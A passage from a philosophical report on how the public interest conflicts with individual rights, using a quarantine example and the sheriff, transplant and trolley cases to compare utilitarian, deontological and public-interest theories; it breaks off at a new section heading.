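# The public interest and individual human rights: how they conflict and how philosophers have analysed the conflict

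## Individual rights, human rights and the general welfare: the conflict stated

The conflict between the public interest and individual rights is an old problem in moral and political philosophy, and in law. It arises when an act or policy would benefit many people but infringe someone's rights. For example, a state might quarantine travellers to stop an epidemic, firefighters might pull down a house that is not yet burning to save the rest of the street, or a government might take a family's land for a reservoir. Most people accept some acts of this kind but not others, so philosophers try to find what separates the acceptable acts from the rest.

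Philosophers disagree about what "the public interest" means. As a first approximation, it can mean the total welfare of everyone affected, with one person's losses set against other people's gains.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart dated the opposition between utilitarianism and natural rights to 1776, the year of the American Declaration of Independence with its unalienable rights. His *Utilitarianism and Natural Rights* (1979) summarises the utilitarian view that people have no rights before there is government and law, and that the test of a good government is the general happiness of the governed. Hart called utilitarianism "a maximising and collective principle" and natural right a "distributive and individualising" one, which gives priority to certain basic interests of each person. In a passage quoted in the article *Rights and Autonomy*, he described how, two centuries later,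 a "widely accepted old faith" in utilitarianism was giving way to a belief in basic human rights, for which nobody had yet found a firm enough foundation.

### Rights and the duties that match them

In ordinary speech the word "right" covers several different things. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, distinguished four: privileges, claims, powers and immunities. The conflict centres on claims, or claim-rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines them as follows: A has a claim-right that B do something exactly when B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim-right to wages because the employer has a duty to the employee to pay them. A child has a claim-right against abuse, and everybody has the matching duty. From here on, "right" on its own means a claim-right.

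The words "to A" matter because an employer who withholds the wages, besides behaving badly, wrongs one particular person, who can complain on their own behalf.

Hohfeld's other three kinds of right are easy to confuse with claims. A traveller at an airport has a privilege of walking out of the terminal if they have no duty to stay. Other people have a duty to leave the doors unlocked only if the traveller also has a claim to that. A health authority has a power if it can change what the traveller may do, for instance by issuing a quarantine order. The traveller has an immunity if the authority lacks that ability, perhaps because a constitution withholds it. So a statute can remove a traveller's legal claim to go free, but a moral claim may survive, and the philosophical dispute is mostly about whether it does.

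The definition of a claim-right specifies to whom a duty is owed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights, nothing follows about how strong the duty is. Joseph Raz's influential account in *Nature of Rights* explains where the duty comes from but also leaves its strength open. On this account, a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's well-being is reason enough to hold others under a duty. The traveller's interest in moving about freely is plausibly reason enough. But a reason can be enough to create a duty and still be outweighed by a stronger reason, and the condition "other things being equal" allows for this.

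A human right is a right that every person has simply as a human being, whether or not a law recognises it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* cites a definition of such rights as "basic moral guarantees" for people in all countries and cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* gives the concept four defining features: human rights are rights (mostly claim-rights), there are many of them, they are universal, and they have high priority. Treaties and constitutions write many of them into law, which is one way for a human right to exist. On the view that matters for moral argument, a human right also exists wherever there are good enough moral reasons for it, so repealing the legal right against slavery does not give a government permission to enslave people.

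High priority is part of the concept of human rights because without it they could not compete with considerations such as national security and prosperity, but this priority is not absolute. The philosopher James Griffin, quoted in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, wanted human rights to be "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant". According to the entry, for example, a government may temporarily suspend freedom of movement during a riot or a wildfire.

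An absolute right is also different from an inalienable one, which its holder cannot give away or lose through bad conduct. People who accept both human rights and prisons usually say that convicted criminals have forfeited some of their freedom of movement, and so they treat that right as alienable. Forfeiture cannot justify quarantining the travellers, because they have committed no crime, so the state needs some other reason to lock them up.

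### Utilitarianism, consequentialism and deontology

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defined utilitarianism as the theory that the objectively right conduct is whatever "will produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", counting everyone whose happiness the conduct affects. Later utilitarians often replaced happiness with welfare or the satisfaction of preferences. In all these versions, equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them.

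Utilitarianism permits sacrificing the few to the many only when doing so produces more total happiness than any alternative. A policy can please most people and still fail this test, because the minority may lose more than the majority gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* therefore rejects the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", a common source of misreading. Utilitarians also do not have to calculate the general happiness consciously, though they are often thought to. Sidgwick argued that the standard of right conduct need not be what people aim at, and that if people promote happiness better by acting from other motives, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

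Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Consequentialists disagree about what makes consequences good. Some include knowledge, fairness or the fulfilment of rights alongside welfare, while utilitarians count only aggregate welfare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the most familiar form of deontology as the view that some choices are wrong however good their effects. On this view, a person may not make such a choice even to stop others from making more choices of the same kind. Most deontologists are still happy to do the most good they can when this requires no forbidden act, and some think that even a serious prohibition gives way when enough is at stake.

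### The quarantine example

In an invented example, a thousand travellers arrive from a region where a new disease is spreading. The health authority can confine them all for three weeks or let them all go. It has no test for infection, and too few travellers would stay at home voluntarily to make any difference. Five per cent of the travellers are infected. Each infected traveller, if let go, would infect 40 other people, of whom one in twenty would die, and the disease would spread no further.

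Fifty travellers are infected. If the authority releases them, they will infect 2,000 people, of whom 100 will die. Confining all the travellers prevents these deaths, but 950 of those confined are not infected and would have harmed nobody.

A utilitarian has to measure these losses in the same unit. If three weeks of confinement is as bad as losing three weeks of life, an assumption that favours the travellers, a thousand travellers lose 21,000 days, or 210 days for each death prevented. Confinement then does less harm if the hundred people it saves live, on average, more than about seven months longer as a result. The calculation leaves out the travellers' lost wages and missed funerals, but also the grief that confinement prevents and the suffering of the 1,900 people who would otherwise fall ill and recover. Only odd assumptions about these omissions would reverse the result.

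One of the 950 is healthy and has done nothing wrong, yet officials are going to lock her in a room for three weeks. If she has a right against anything, she would seem to have one against that. The officials can answer that they do not know which of the thousand travellers are healthy. They can add, correctly, that releasing one at random would cause a tenth of a death on average (a 5 per cent chance of infection, times 40 infections, times a one-in-twenty chance of death). She may reply, also correctly, that this figure is an average for the group and that she herself is a danger to no one.

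### Three claims that cannot all hold

The difficulty can be put as three claims, each of which has considerable appeal:

1. We should always do what is best overall.
2. People have rights against certain kinds of treatment, and it is wrong to treat them in those ways.
3. Sometimes the best outcome requires treating someone in one of those ways.

If the treatment is confinement of the innocent, the first and third claims together imply that the authority ought to confine the travellers, while the second implies that it ought not to. Removing the contradiction requires rejecting or weakening at least one of the three claims.

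The British philosopher Philippa Foot, an opponent of consequentialism, traced the appeal of the first claim to the "rather simple thought" that nobody can be right to choose a worse outcome over a better one. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traced it to an idea that people use everywhere, not only in ethics, that it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the option that better achieves a worthwhile goal. Governments constantly reason in this way. Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), observed that when a community pursues a collective goal such as economic efficiency, it can justify giving one person less simply by showing that this produces a greater benefit overall. This is normal politics for subsidies and taxes, but people begin to resist the reasoning when it is applied to somebody's liberty or life.

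The three claims contradict one another only if the second is taken in a strong sense. If a right instead gives others a duty of some unspecified weight, the authority could have a duty to each traveller not to confine her and still act rightly in confining her, and all three claims would be consistent. But rights would then never determine whether an act is wrong. A right would be overridden whenever the best outcome required the treatment, and in all other cases the treatment would already be wrong for lack of a sufficient benefit. Someone who keeps the first claim can still talk about rights, but has to explain what difference they make.

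Utilitarians mostly keep the first claim and reinterpret the second, while deontologists give up the first. Some philosophers also resist the third, for two quite different reasons. Some utilitarians argue on factual grounds that violating rights very seldom leads to the best result once one counts fear, abuse and bad precedent. Foot objected to the idea of a "best outcome" itself. At the end of *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, she suggested that there may be "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs. She thought that benevolent people compare outcomes only among acts that justice permits, and that the comparison has no clear sense when one of the acts is unjust.

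Scheffler was not persuaded. He replied that it seems natural, and not only to consequentialists, to describe a hard case by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results on the whole than respecting them. The quarantine example supports him, at least as an account of how people ordinarily understand such cases. Someone who thinks the confinement unjust can still see that a hundred fewer people die if it goes ahead, and that this is a reason in its favour, without which the case would not be hard.

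### Whether the right exists, how much it weighs, and who should decide

Arguments about cases like the quarantine often stall because people are answering different questions: whether the travellers have a right against confinement at all, how much that right weighs against 100 lives, and who should decide.

Two officials can both support the quarantine and disagree about the first question. One thinks that nobody has a right to walk about as a possible carrier of a deadly disease, so the travellers lose nothing they had a right to. The other thinks that they do have a right to go free but that it is outweighed. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink 2023) distinguishes contributory rights, which are considerations that count towards a verdict, from resultant rights, which are what a person is entitled to once everything has been weighed. The second official thinks the travellers have a contributory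 right to go free but not a resultant one. Brink warns that those who recognise only resultant rights find it hard to make sense of an overridden right, while those who recognise only contributory rights find it hard to see how a right could ever be decisive. The officials' disagreement matters in practice because the second has a reason to offer the travellers compensation that the first seems to lack.

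The question of weight arises only for someone who has accepted that there is a right. Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, held that special circumstances can override rights of any kind in principle, and used an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, the destruction of a house to stop a fire from spreading. She added that it typically takes more to justify interfering with people than to justify withholding goods or services from them. On that view the authority needs a stronger case for locking the travellers in than for refusing to pay their hotel bills. How strong is hard to say, and the numbers matter. If only one traveller in two hundred were infected, the same confinement would detain 995 healthy people and prevent 10 deaths. Someone who thinks that 100 lives are enough has not yet said whether 10 are. (The residents may have rights of their own against exposure to infection, in which case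 part of the contest is between one right and another.)

The last question is which institutions should decide which issues. Dworkin described a utilitarian approach to it in the *Introduction* to his book. On this approach, society may advance the general welfare more securely by giving each type of question to the institutions competent to judge it than by assuming that all institutions can calculate equally well. For example, an epidemiologist is better placed than a judge to estimate the infection rate, while a judge is better placed to hear a traveller who says she has already had the disease. A defender of rights can also accept a division of labour, but on the different ground that a body pursuing a public goal may be a poor judge of its own limits.

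Deciding who should have the power to restrict rights, and by what procedure, does not settle whether a particular restriction is morally right. Someone can consistently think a quarantine is wrong but that courts should defer to the health authority, because judges who second-guess epidemiologists will make worse decisions over many cases. Someone can also think the quarantine is right but object to letting officials order one without a hearing.

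The report next discusses the meaning of "the public interest", because on some accounts rights are already part of it. It then turns to cases in which promoting welfare seems to require violating a right, the utilitarian replies, and the utilitarian theories that make room for rights. The opposing arguments follow, namely that persons are separate, that rights are constraints, and that rights are trumps. Because the next questions depend on these positions, the report only then asks when a right may be overridden, for how large a gain, and what the person who bears the loss may claim afterwards. The last section before the conclusion covers human rights law, where courts have to answer these questions in actual cases.

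## What "the public interest" means, and whether rights are part of it

The first section provisionally defined the public interest as the total welfare of everyone affected. There are other accounts, and the choice of account determines whether a right can oppose the public interest.

Sceptics doubt that "the public interest" has a definite meaning. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes their view that "X is in the public interest" is a covert way of saying "I like X". The political philosopher Brian Barry disagreed. In *The Public Interest* (1964), he started from everyday political argument, such as a tribunal's claim that the public interest requires journalists to disclose their sources. He held that such claims refer to a fairly definite range of considerations. Much of the theory might be confused, he thought, but people can use a concept well and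 still talk rubbish about it.

In *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), Virginia Held sorted theories of the public interest into three classes. Preponderance theories equate it with the greater weight of individual interests, common interest theories with the interests that everyone shares, and unitary theories with a single scheme of values that covers everybody's valid claims. Jaede's *The Concept of the Common Good* lists the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's three classes as aggregative, procedural and unitary. Her aggregative class includes both the greatest total happiness and conditions that benefit every member of society. Held's division is more useful here because it separates these two ideas, and a policy can raise the total while ruining somebody. Adding Mansbridge's procedural class to Held's three gives four accounts.

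### The sum of individual interests

Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, called the community a "fictitious body" and its interest "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". For Bentham, something is in a person's interest when it tends to increase their total pleasure or reduce their total pain. A government measure is good for the community when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than it tends to reduce it. Several rival measures could pass this test as literally stated, so choosing between them also requires the standard of the greatest total happiness.

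On this account the quarantine from the first section is in the public interest. A healthy traveller's 21 days count only as a loss within the sum, so a policy can be in the public interest and still infringe somebody's right. According to Jaede, Bentham acknowledged later in life the danger that a government might sacrifice the wellbeing of a minority to increase the sum.

### What people share as members of the public

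For Barry, by contrast, a policy is in someone's interest if it "increases his opportunities to get what he wants", whatever that may be. People can therefore be wrong about their interests, as voters are when they misjudge the effects of an economic policy. They can also recognise that a policy is in their interest and still oppose it as unfair.

A policy is in someone's interest only in comparison with some alternative, and if every alternative is allowed, hardly any policy is in everyone's interest. Barry pointed out that he would gain more from a tax of a pound a head, paid to him, than from any ordinary proposal, and that everyone else could say the same. So he began by comparing only proposals that treat everyone affected in the same way. For assault, the obvious proposals are to forbid it to everyone or to allow it to everyone, and everyone can expect to do better if it is forbidden.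 The restriction to equal treatment rules out arrangements like that of the Spartans and the Helots, in which one class can assault the other with impunity.

Barry used a wage dispute to show how much each person gives up under the restriction. An industry has a million pounds for pay rises and a hundred trade unions with a thousand members each. If every union claims the whole sum for its own members, each worker has a claim for £1,000 and the claims add up to £100 million. A single union for all the workers could ask for only £10 each, which is much less than the separate unions would demand but is the most that all the workers can get equally.

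This restriction already provides some of the protection that rights would. On Bentham's account, letting a majority assault a minority could in principle be in the public interest, if the majority enjoyed it enough. Barry's account rules this out because it excludes unequal proposals from the comparison.

Most policies, however, affect people unequally. For these, Barry distinguished the capacities in which a policy affects someone, such as parent or house owner. Everyone is also a member of the public, and a policy is in the public interest if it benefits everyone in that capacity. A journalist may agree that forcing journalists to disclose their sources would make the country slightly safer, and so benefit her as a member of the public, but expect to lose more as a journalist. Barry would say the policy is in the public interest but against her *net* interest, the balance of all her gains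 and losses.

The healthy traveller is in the same position as the journalist. Suppose she lives in a city of a million people, all equally likely to be among the hundred the disease would kill. The quarantine then lowers her own risk of death by one in ten thousand. If she has 40 years left to live, she gains about a day and a half of life as a member of the public, but she loses 21 days to the quarantine, so she is worse off on balance.

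Barry concluded that in such cases the public interest "has to be balanced against the special interests involved". He did not think the balancing could be neutral. The public would get the cheapest and fastest legal system if the state conscripted lawyers to work twelve hours a day for subsistence rations. Almost nobody would recommend this, but anyone who rejects it has already decided what lawyers may reasonably expect for their work.

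Held objected that Barry gives net interests no role in identifying the public interest, although a person who asserts an interest would normally base it on net interests. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) replies that over a long and varied series of policies, each in the public interest in Barry's sense, the special losses will tend to fall on different people, and most people can expect a net gain. The journalist who loses by disclosure, for example, pays lower prices when a court breaks up a cartel. The article admits exceptions, such as when benefits are proportional to existing wealth and so keep going to the same people. The reply also works better for small losses than for large ones. Later policies may make up for the traveller's loss of three weeks' wages, but they can't make up for missing her father's death.

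A stricter common interest account would meet Held's objection by requiring a policy to leave everyone better off on balance. Neither the quarantine nor almost any other policy would then be in the public interest. Conflicts with rights would be rarer but still possible. Suppose the authority secretly reads everyone's medical records, finds the infected early, and makes every resident safer without noticeably harming any of them. Everyone would be better off, but some residents could still complain that the authority had no right to read their records.

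### The outcome of a proper procedure

In the encyclopedia entry *Public Interest*, the political scientist Pendleton Herring describes a "formal" sense of the term, in which the public interest is the objective of the duly authorised organs of government, or the expression of majority rule. In this sense, a policy is in the public interest because people with the authority to do so decided on it by the proper procedure.

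The procedural account differs from the more modest idea of trusting a majority to find out what the public interest is. Barry attributed that idea to Rousseau, who imagined citizens voting on which policy would benefit them all alike. Condorcet's formula implies that if each of a thousand voters has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a 51 per cent majority is right about 69 per cent of the time. The vote is then fallible evidence of the public interest, whereas the procedural account recognises no public interest independent of the vote that the vote could get wrong.

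On the procedural view, whatever a legislature decides after a proper debate is in the public interest, whether it orders the quarantine or releases the travellers. Either decision can conflict with a right, since even a flawless procedure can end in a vote to lock up innocent people. A less attractive consequence is that nobody could coherently accuse a properly elected legislature of misjudging the public interest, although people constantly do so and seem to understand one another. Glendon Schubert, whose work Herring discusses, tried to supply a way to judge the procedure itself by how far its decisions accommodate the affected interests and how seldom the losers ask the courts or the legislature for a change. But a procedure could also look good by this measure because the losers were too weak to go to court.

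Other writers think of the public interest as the result of an ideal procedure. For Walter Lippmann, quoted by Herring, it is presumably what people would choose if they "saw clearly, thought rationally, acted disinterestedly and benevolently". Whether a right can oppose the public interest then depends on what these ideal people care about. If they are only benevolent, they may choose just what Bentham would. If they also refuse to violate rights, no violation is ever in the public interest. But in that case we have to know what would violate the travellers' rights before we can work out what the ideal people would choose.

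### A single scheme of value

Jaede, summarising Mansbridge, says that unitary theories define the common good by a supposedly higher purpose such as God or the nation. Aquinas, for example, identified the common good with God. Held pointed out that in these theories one consistent scheme determines both what is good for the community and what each person may validly claim, and this is the feature that matters for the conflict with rights.

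On such an account, a valid individual claim cannot conflict with the public interest, so when an individual and a public authority disagree, at most one of them has a valid claim. If the scheme as a whole supports the quarantine, the traveller who demands her release is mistaken about what she is entitled to. If it supports leaving innocent people free, the health authority is mistaken about the public interest.

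Dictatorships have found this view useful. Jaede cites the Nazi maxim that the general good comes before personal welfare, and the essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes how antidemocrats of the left and the right treated conflict within society as a disease for public authority to cure. But a unitary theory need not side with the state. One that put the dignity of each person first would condemn sacrificing individuals in this way. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, writing just after the Second World War, wanted a common good that was more than a collection of private goods but did not sacrifice individuals as a hive sacrifices its bees.

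Even a humane unitary account must reject the view of officials who support the quarantine but think it overrides a claim the healthy traveller has. On a unitary account, she has no such claim and is merely unlucky. In Brink's terms, from the first section, a unitary theorist recognises resultant rights but no contributory ones. That makes the theory tidy, but it settles by definition a question that most people would want to argue about.

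### Common good, aggregate welfare and public goods

Philosophers often use "common good" to mean something narrower than total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* defines it as the facilities and interests that members of a community have a special obligation to care about because of their relationship to one another. Its examples include roads, courts, clean air and civil liberties. Total welfare involves no such relationship. A utilitarian thinks that even parents should look after their own children only when, and because, this produces the most happiness overall.

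The difference affects the quarantine if the travellers are foreigners changing planes. A utilitarian counts their 21 days in full, but it is less clear that those days count towards the common good of a city to which the travellers do not belong. People have human rights wherever they are, so an appeal to the common good can protect those rights less than it seems to.

In economics, "public goods", in the plural, are goods that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Examples include street lighting, national defence and freedom from an epidemic. The category only partly overlaps with the common good. The encyclopedia entry includes support for universities and the arts in the common good, though these may not be in each individual's interest. The theory of public goods explains why a market supplies too little infection control,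 since everyone would like other people to pay for it. It does not settle whether the authority should make a thousand travellers bear the burden for a million residents.

### Rights that serve everyone

So a real conflict is possible on three of the four accounts. But some philosophers think such conflict is less common, or less deep, than it looks, because rights themselves serve the public.

Joseph Raz argued that many rights carry weight partly because they benefit people other than the holder. Most people never publish anything, so they benefit far more from living in a country with a free press than from their own right to publish. Raz thought this shared benefit helps explain why free expression deserves more protection than each speaker's own interest in speaking would justify. John Finnis, a natural law philosopher, made the related argument in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980)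 that respect for human rights is itself a fundamental part of the common good. He therefore thought it misleading to speak of rights as subject to the common good, as if the two were separate.

Raz's point applies to Barry's example. If journalists have to name their sources, some sources will stop talking, and the whole public will know less. The dispute is therefore partly between two things the public wants, as well as between the public and one profession.

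In *Individual Rights and Collective Goods* (1989), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argued that if rights were only means to such shared benefits, they could have no weight of their own against those benefits. There would be no reason to keep a right once it stopped promoting the benefit it served or got in its way. For example, if the only reason to protect sources were to keep the public informed, a journalist would have no grounds to resist disclosure whenever disclosure informed the public better.

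Raz did not go that far, since on his account the holder's own interest still grounds the right. But if a hermit keeps a diary that no one else will ever read, her right that the police leave it alone has only the weight of her own interest, whereas a journalist's right over a notebook also has the weight of the readers' interests. It is plausible that the police should need a better reason to seize the notebook. The same reasoning is much less plausible for detention or torture, because hardly anyone believes that mistreating a hermit is easier to justify than mistreating a popular doctor.

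A defender of Raz can reply that the hermit's right does serve others, because everyone is more secure where the police detain nobody without cause. The general practice does have this benefit, but it would survive if the police detained only the hermit, because nobody would hear about it.

Finnis's version is more favourable to the traveller. If respect for each member's rights is part of the common good, her right counts because she is a member, whether or not anyone else benefits. But the conflict then arises within the common good, because public health and her liberty are both parts of it and the authority still has to choose between them. Finnis accepted that most human rights are limited by one another and by other aspects of the common good, which leaves open the original question of how far they are limited.

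Alexy reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He agreed that a state of affairs in which people have rights and others respect them is itself a collective good. If this good consists only of people having rights and others respecting them, mentioning it adds nothing to the list of rights. If it also includes the trust and readiness to cooperate that come with secure rights, those additional elements are not rights and can conflict with someone's right in the usual way.

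Alexy also argued that some rights do not depend on their usefulness to the public. People who argue seriously with someone treat that person as able to judge reasons. In his example, something is wrong with saying that a more intelligent listener would see through the argument but that this one must let it convince her. Anyone who can take part as an equal in justifying rules would act against her own interests by agreeing to a social order that did not take her seriously as an individual. Alexy conceded that respecting people in an argument does not by itself commit anyone to respecting them elsewhere, so his case depends heavily on this claim about what autonomous people could agree to. Still, it gives the hermit the same standing as the doctor, because the hermit can also take part in the argument.

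### The public interest restated as the rights of many

Another way to soften the opposition is to describe the public interest itself in terms of rights, as courts often do. National security then means protecting each citizen's right to life, and the quarantine sets the liberty of a thousand travellers against the right to life of a million residents.

The restatement is a useful reminder that there are people on both sides. The hundred who would die of the disease have as much at stake as anyone could, and it would be odd if only the travellers could appeal to their rights. The restatement also limits which benefits count. Alexy imagined two governments that both aim at full employment, one only so that people can exercise a right to choose their work, the other mainly for social harmony and general welfare. When full employment conflicts with something else, the first government may give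 no weight to social harmony or general welfare. In the same way, an authority that defends the quarantine purely as a protection of the right to life may count the deaths it prevents but not the benefit of saving the tourist season.

But although both claims are called rights, they involve different duties. The traveller claims that the authority should not lock her up. A resident who demands the quarantine claims that the authority should protect him by confining a healthy woman who is no danger to him. He may have a right to such protection, but it does not follow from his right not to be killed and needs a separate argument.

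Comparing the traveller with one resident at a time also leaves out the number of people affected. The quarantine spares each resident a one in ten thousand risk of death, which on the earlier assumptions is worth about a day and a half of life. The traveller, who would lose 21 days, has more at stake than any one resident. The authority's case depends on adding up a million small risks, as Bentham would have done. One could instead compare her with one of the hundred people who would die without the quarantine, whose loss is far greater than hers, but nobody knows who they are. Alexy noticed the same gap between group and individual in the case of employment, where a higher rate improves the chances of a group's members without securing any particular person's right to work.

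Finally, some public interests cannot convincingly be translated into individual rights. Beautiful towns are good for the people who live in them, and Alexy thought that the state may have a duty to foster such things. Someone who recognises only rights has to deny that beauty is an important public good or else invent a right to it, which any resident could presumably enforce against the planning department. The same difficulty arises with more basic interests. In a case Alexy discusses, the German Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether a trial could go ahead when the stress might give the accused a stroke or a heart attack. It weighed the right to life and bodily integrity against the public interest in a working criminal justice system. One could redescribe that interest as the right of future victims to protection from crime, but it would be hard to say who they are, or whether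 this particular trial would protect any of them.

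## Cases where maximising welfare requires violating a right, and the utilitarian replies

Many people who believe in rights would support the quarantine, so it is a weak test of utilitarianism. Critics of the theory have looked for clearer conflicts, in which almost everybody thinks the act that does the most good is wrong.

### The cases

The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey introduced the most famous of these cases in 1957 to attack the utilitarian view that punishment is justified by the good it does, such as deterring crime. J. J. C. Smart retold it in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which he defended the theory and Williams argued against it in separate essays. The sheriff of a small town foresees riots in which hundreds of people will die, and he can prevent them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In the version that gives utilitarians the most trouble,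 the sheriff also has excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, used a similar case with smaller numbers. A mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who the real culprit is, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compared this with the case of a man driving a runaway tram, who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In both cases the choice is between one death and five, yet most people say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, and are appalled at the thought of framing somebody.

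One might attribute this reaction to the corruption of the courts. Foot agreed that the corruption was very important, but she removed it from the example by supposing that a private citizen kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. People find that horrifying too.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, refined a case she had first presented in 1976. A surgeon whose transplants always succeed has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he politely refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate without the man's consent.

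All these cases involve killing, and perhaps people are reacting only to that. To test this, suppose a city wants to know why old people fall at home. It hides cameras in the flat of a woman who has refused to take part in the research, and records her for a year. Two researchers watch the recordings and then destroy them. What they learn spares a thousand people a broken hip. The woman never finds out, and her life goes exactly as it would have without the cameras. Many people would still say the city wronged her. A utilitarian who counts only happiness has no loss of hers to weigh against the benefit. One who counts the satisfaction of preferences does, because she did not want to be filmed, but a single frustrated preference will hardly outweigh a thousand broken hips.

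### The argument against utilitarianism

Critics use each of these cases in the same way. For the sheriff, the argument runs:

1. If utilitarianism is true, people ought always to do what produces the most welfare overall.
2. In the sheriff's situation, framing the innocent man produces the most welfare overall.
3. So if utilitarianism is true, the sheriff ought to frame him.
4. The sheriff ought not to frame him.
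5. So utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid and its first premise states the theory, so a utilitarian has to question either the facts of the case or the verdict that framing an innocent person is wrong. It does not matter that no such sheriff has ever existed, because utilitarianism is a claim about what makes any act right, and one possible exception is enough to refute it.

The verdict can also be defended without appealing to a feeling of horror. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, accepted that the general happiness is relevant to which punishments a state may inflict, but he thought that whether a punishment is just is a separate and more basic question that must be answered first. As a retributivist, he justified punishment by what the offender deserves, and an innocent man deserves none. He also argued that utilitarians who judge systems of rules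 instead of single acts face the same problem, since an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

The tram case strengthens the critics' position because it shows that they do consider the number of deaths. They are willing to let one man die instead of five, and object only to certain ways of causing his death. But the case also leaves them having to explain why the way he dies matters so much. Without an explanation, a utilitarian can say that their verdict about the judge is a prejudice.

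### Why one death for five seems acceptable on the tram but not in the courtroom

Catholic moral theology has an old answer in the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes what people intend, as a goal or as a means to one, from what they merely foresee. It holds that people may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that they may not intend. The tram driver foresees the workman's death but does not need it. If the man survived by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not, as Foot put it, jump off and "brain him with a crowbar". The judge, however, needs his victim to die, and if hanging fails, he must have him killed some other way.

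The doctrine does not excuse every harm that people foresee but do not want. Foot gave the example of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not aim to kill anyone, but earning a living could not justify causing deaths, and they were still murderers.

One difficulty is deciding what a person intends. Foot described a party of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. They have a stick of dynamite, and might argue that they intend only to blow him out of the opening and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, but it is hard to say how close a harm has to be to someone's aim before it counts as part of that aim. The judge could try the same argument, since he needs the mob only to believe that the culprit is dead.

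Foot's main objection to double effect was a case in which the death is plainly a side effect but the act still seems wrong. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. In a second case, a doctor has a limited supply of a drug and can save either one patient who needs all of it or five others who each need a fifth. Foot thought that the doctor should save the five. In both cases one patient's death is foreseen but not intended, so double effect gives no reason to treat them differently, yet manufacturing the gas seems much worse than giving the drug to the five.

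She explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure others from positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. There may be something wrong with people who let strangers in distant countries starve, but letting them starve is not the same as sending them poisoned food. Even parents, whose duty to help is the strictest, may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

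The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The doctor with the scarce drug is choosing only whom to help. The judge, the surgeon and the hospital with the gas would have to injure one person to help others, which is much harder to justify.

This is a better explanation than double effect, but Thomson found a case it does not fit. The driver has fainted, and a bystander by the track can throw a switch that will turn the tram. If he does nothing, he fails to save five people but kills nobody, whereas if he throws the switch, he kills one person to help five, just as the surgeon would. Foot's account therefore seems to forbid throwing the switch, but Thomson thought that he may throw it.

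One response is to deny that he may. Thomson herself eventually did, as Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a later essay collection of the same title. Another is to keep Foot's distinction and add others. In the same collection, Fiona Woollard argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal, and that tram cases show that further distinctions are also needed.

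Another natural explanation, which Thomson rejected, is that the surgeon's act is wrong because the surgeon uses the young man, whereas the bystander does not use the workman. Her test for using someone was whether the plan would still work if the victim vanished just beforehand. Without the young man the surgeon has no organs, but the bystander could still turn the tram onto the empty track. She then altered the layout so that the side track loops back towards the five, and the tram would hit them from the other direction if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs him there. Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference, so she concluded that using someone cannot be what makes the surgeon's act wrong.

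Her own answer in 1985 was that the bystander may turn the tram because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and does so without using means that infringe any important right of that person's. The surgeon does not redirect a threat, since organ failure threatens his patients and a knife would kill the young man. Pushing a very heavy man off a footbridge to stop the tram does redirect the threat, but toppling him off the bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. The judge fails on the same ground, because even if one describes him as turning the mob's anger from five people to one, he does it by framing and executing a man.

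Thomson also applied the test to a public official. A mayor has set out picnic tables on a disused track for convalescents from the city hospital, and has guaranteed that no tram will ever run there. A convalescent is eating his lunch on the track when the mayor, out for a walk, comes upon the switch. Thomson thought it clear that the mayor must not turn the tram, because the guarantee gave the man a right not to have a tram sent down that track, and she was surprised that other people disagreed.

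Foot's account fits most people's verdicts quite closely, but she admitted that it was unclear to her why redirecting a threat, and nothing else, should be exempt. A utilitarian may suspect that she has described a pattern in people's reactions without finding a reason for it. That suspicion seems fair about the details of her account, but less so about the broad idea that doing harm needs more justification than failing to prevent it, which people rely on well beyond tram cases. Foot claimed only that rejecting double effect does not force anyone to decide every case by the size of the evil.

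These distinctions also apply to the quarantine. The health authority does not need the healthy traveller, since it could protect the city just as well if she had never boarded the plane. She therefore cannot complain that anyone is using her, as the young man could complain about the surgeon. But officials would themselves be locking her up to protect other people, so on Foot's account she still has a serious objection.

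### The reply that the facts would never be like this

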